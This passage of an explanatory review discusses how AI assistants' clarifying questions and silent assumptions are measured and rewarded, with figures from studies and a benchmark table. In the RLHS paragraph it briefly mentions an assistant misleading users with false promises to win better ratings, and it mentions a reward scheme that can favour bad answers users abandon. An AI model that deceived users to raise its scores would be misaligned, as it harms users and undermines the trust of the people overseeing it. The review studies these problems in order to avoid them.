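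In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures showed no sign of a problem. If misreadings followed the same pattern as other failures, k would be at most about 0.5. But Claude had to infer what users wanted from the same logs, so it may have mistaken some satisfied users for disappointed ones, or the reverse. Potts and Sudhof also tested newer models on WildChat requests and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. That test used only single-message conversations, so it provides little evidence about whether users of newer models object more often.

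The users who do object aren't typical either. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), 59% of failures were visible among the most skilled users, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Part of this gap comes from how skill was measured, since a model rated users partly on whether they refined and questioned the answers. Still, a model trained on corrections will learn mostly from people who can already steer it, even though less skilled users may have more need of its clarifying questions.

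Researchers handle missing feedback in different ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out conversations without a second user message. When a user moves on to something unrelated, their method gives the previous answer a score close to zero or slightly positive, so a bad answer can be slightly rewarded if the user gives up on it and changes the subject. For requests without follow-up, Jin and colleagues sample 64 replies and use a reward model, given the summary of the user's history, to pick the best and the worst.

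*RLHS* instead shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge. It compares valuing advice by this outcome with valuing it by what the user believes after the conversation, which the assistant can distort with false promises. The simulation can be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user.

People can tell from an outcome that a guess was wrong only if they know what the user needed. In the experiment with people, shoppers who had wrongly rejected a suitable product also got no new information before rating the chatbot again.

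### Counting silent assumptions

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an assistant checks its assumptions. Its tasks come from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like production and delivery routes. A user might describe a courier's stops without saying whether the courier has to return to the start, and the answer changes the mathematical problem.

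The researchers took 100 fully specified problems and hid 178 requirements from the assistant. A simulated user knows the requirements but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant gets credit for a requirement only if it asks about it, or explicitly checks its assumption, before declaring itself ready. Treating an unconfirmed requirement as settled counts as a silent assumption, even if the assistant is right. This scoring separates confirmed requirements from lucky guesses, which a label on the result can't do.

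The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. ORPilot is an interview procedure adapted from earlier work, and InterOPT is the researchers' own method, which keeps a running list of gaps in the request.

| Method | Conversations that recovered every important requirement | Silent assumptions per conversation | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open questions, ORPilot | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
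| Open questions, InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Multiple choice | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice, InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT with multiple choice recovered the most, but it asked roughly 24 extra questions for every silent assumption it avoided, while ORPilot asked about four. Some silent assumptions are correct, so preventing one mistake takes even more questions. Every problem in the benchmark has something missing, so it doesn't test whether an assistant refrains from asking questions when a request is complete.

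### When a question shapes the answer

STaR-GATE and *Ask Before You Optimize* both fix the user's wishes before the conversation starts. Real users may form some of their wishes while answering the assistant's questions. Potts and Sudhof describe skilled users as refining their goals while they work with the assistant. If the assistant asks "Tomato or cream?" and a user who has never thought about pasta sauce picks cream, the question may have created that preference. A reward for predicting the final choice would then credit the assistant with understanding a wish it had helped create.

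Multiple-choice questions make this more likely. Ge and colleagues gave their simulated user three suggested answers and a fourth option to write its own. In 132 of 1,129 cases, or about 12%, none of the suggestions fit. In a version without the fourth option, the user had to choose the closest suggestion. That choice would look like a real preference in a log, and the assistant could build the wrong thing with the user's apparent consent.

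This objection is weaker when the user means something specific. A person asking about Louisville usually has one team in mind, and being asked "Men's or women's?" doesn't change which team that is. The objection matters more for recipes, essays and travel plans, where the user may not have decided what they want.

An assistant also influences what users want when it guesses instead of asking. A finished recipe for tomato sauce may influence the user more than a question would, because it presents one option in detail and none of the others. The fair comparison is therefore between what users choose after a question and what they choose after a guess.

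Developers can also measure the effect by randomly offering some users a choice between tomato and cream and asking others an open question about the sauce they want. If 50% choose cream from the list but only 20% mention it unprompted, the wording clearly matters. This wouldn't show whether the list created a wish for cream or reminded people of one they already had, but asking them again after the meal would help.

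A reward based on a user's original aim can penalise a question that helps them discover a better one. Suppose June asks for a pasta recipe and realises, while answering a clarifying question, that she would rather bake bread. STaR-GATE would still score the conversation by how well it predicts a pasta recipe written before she changed her mind.
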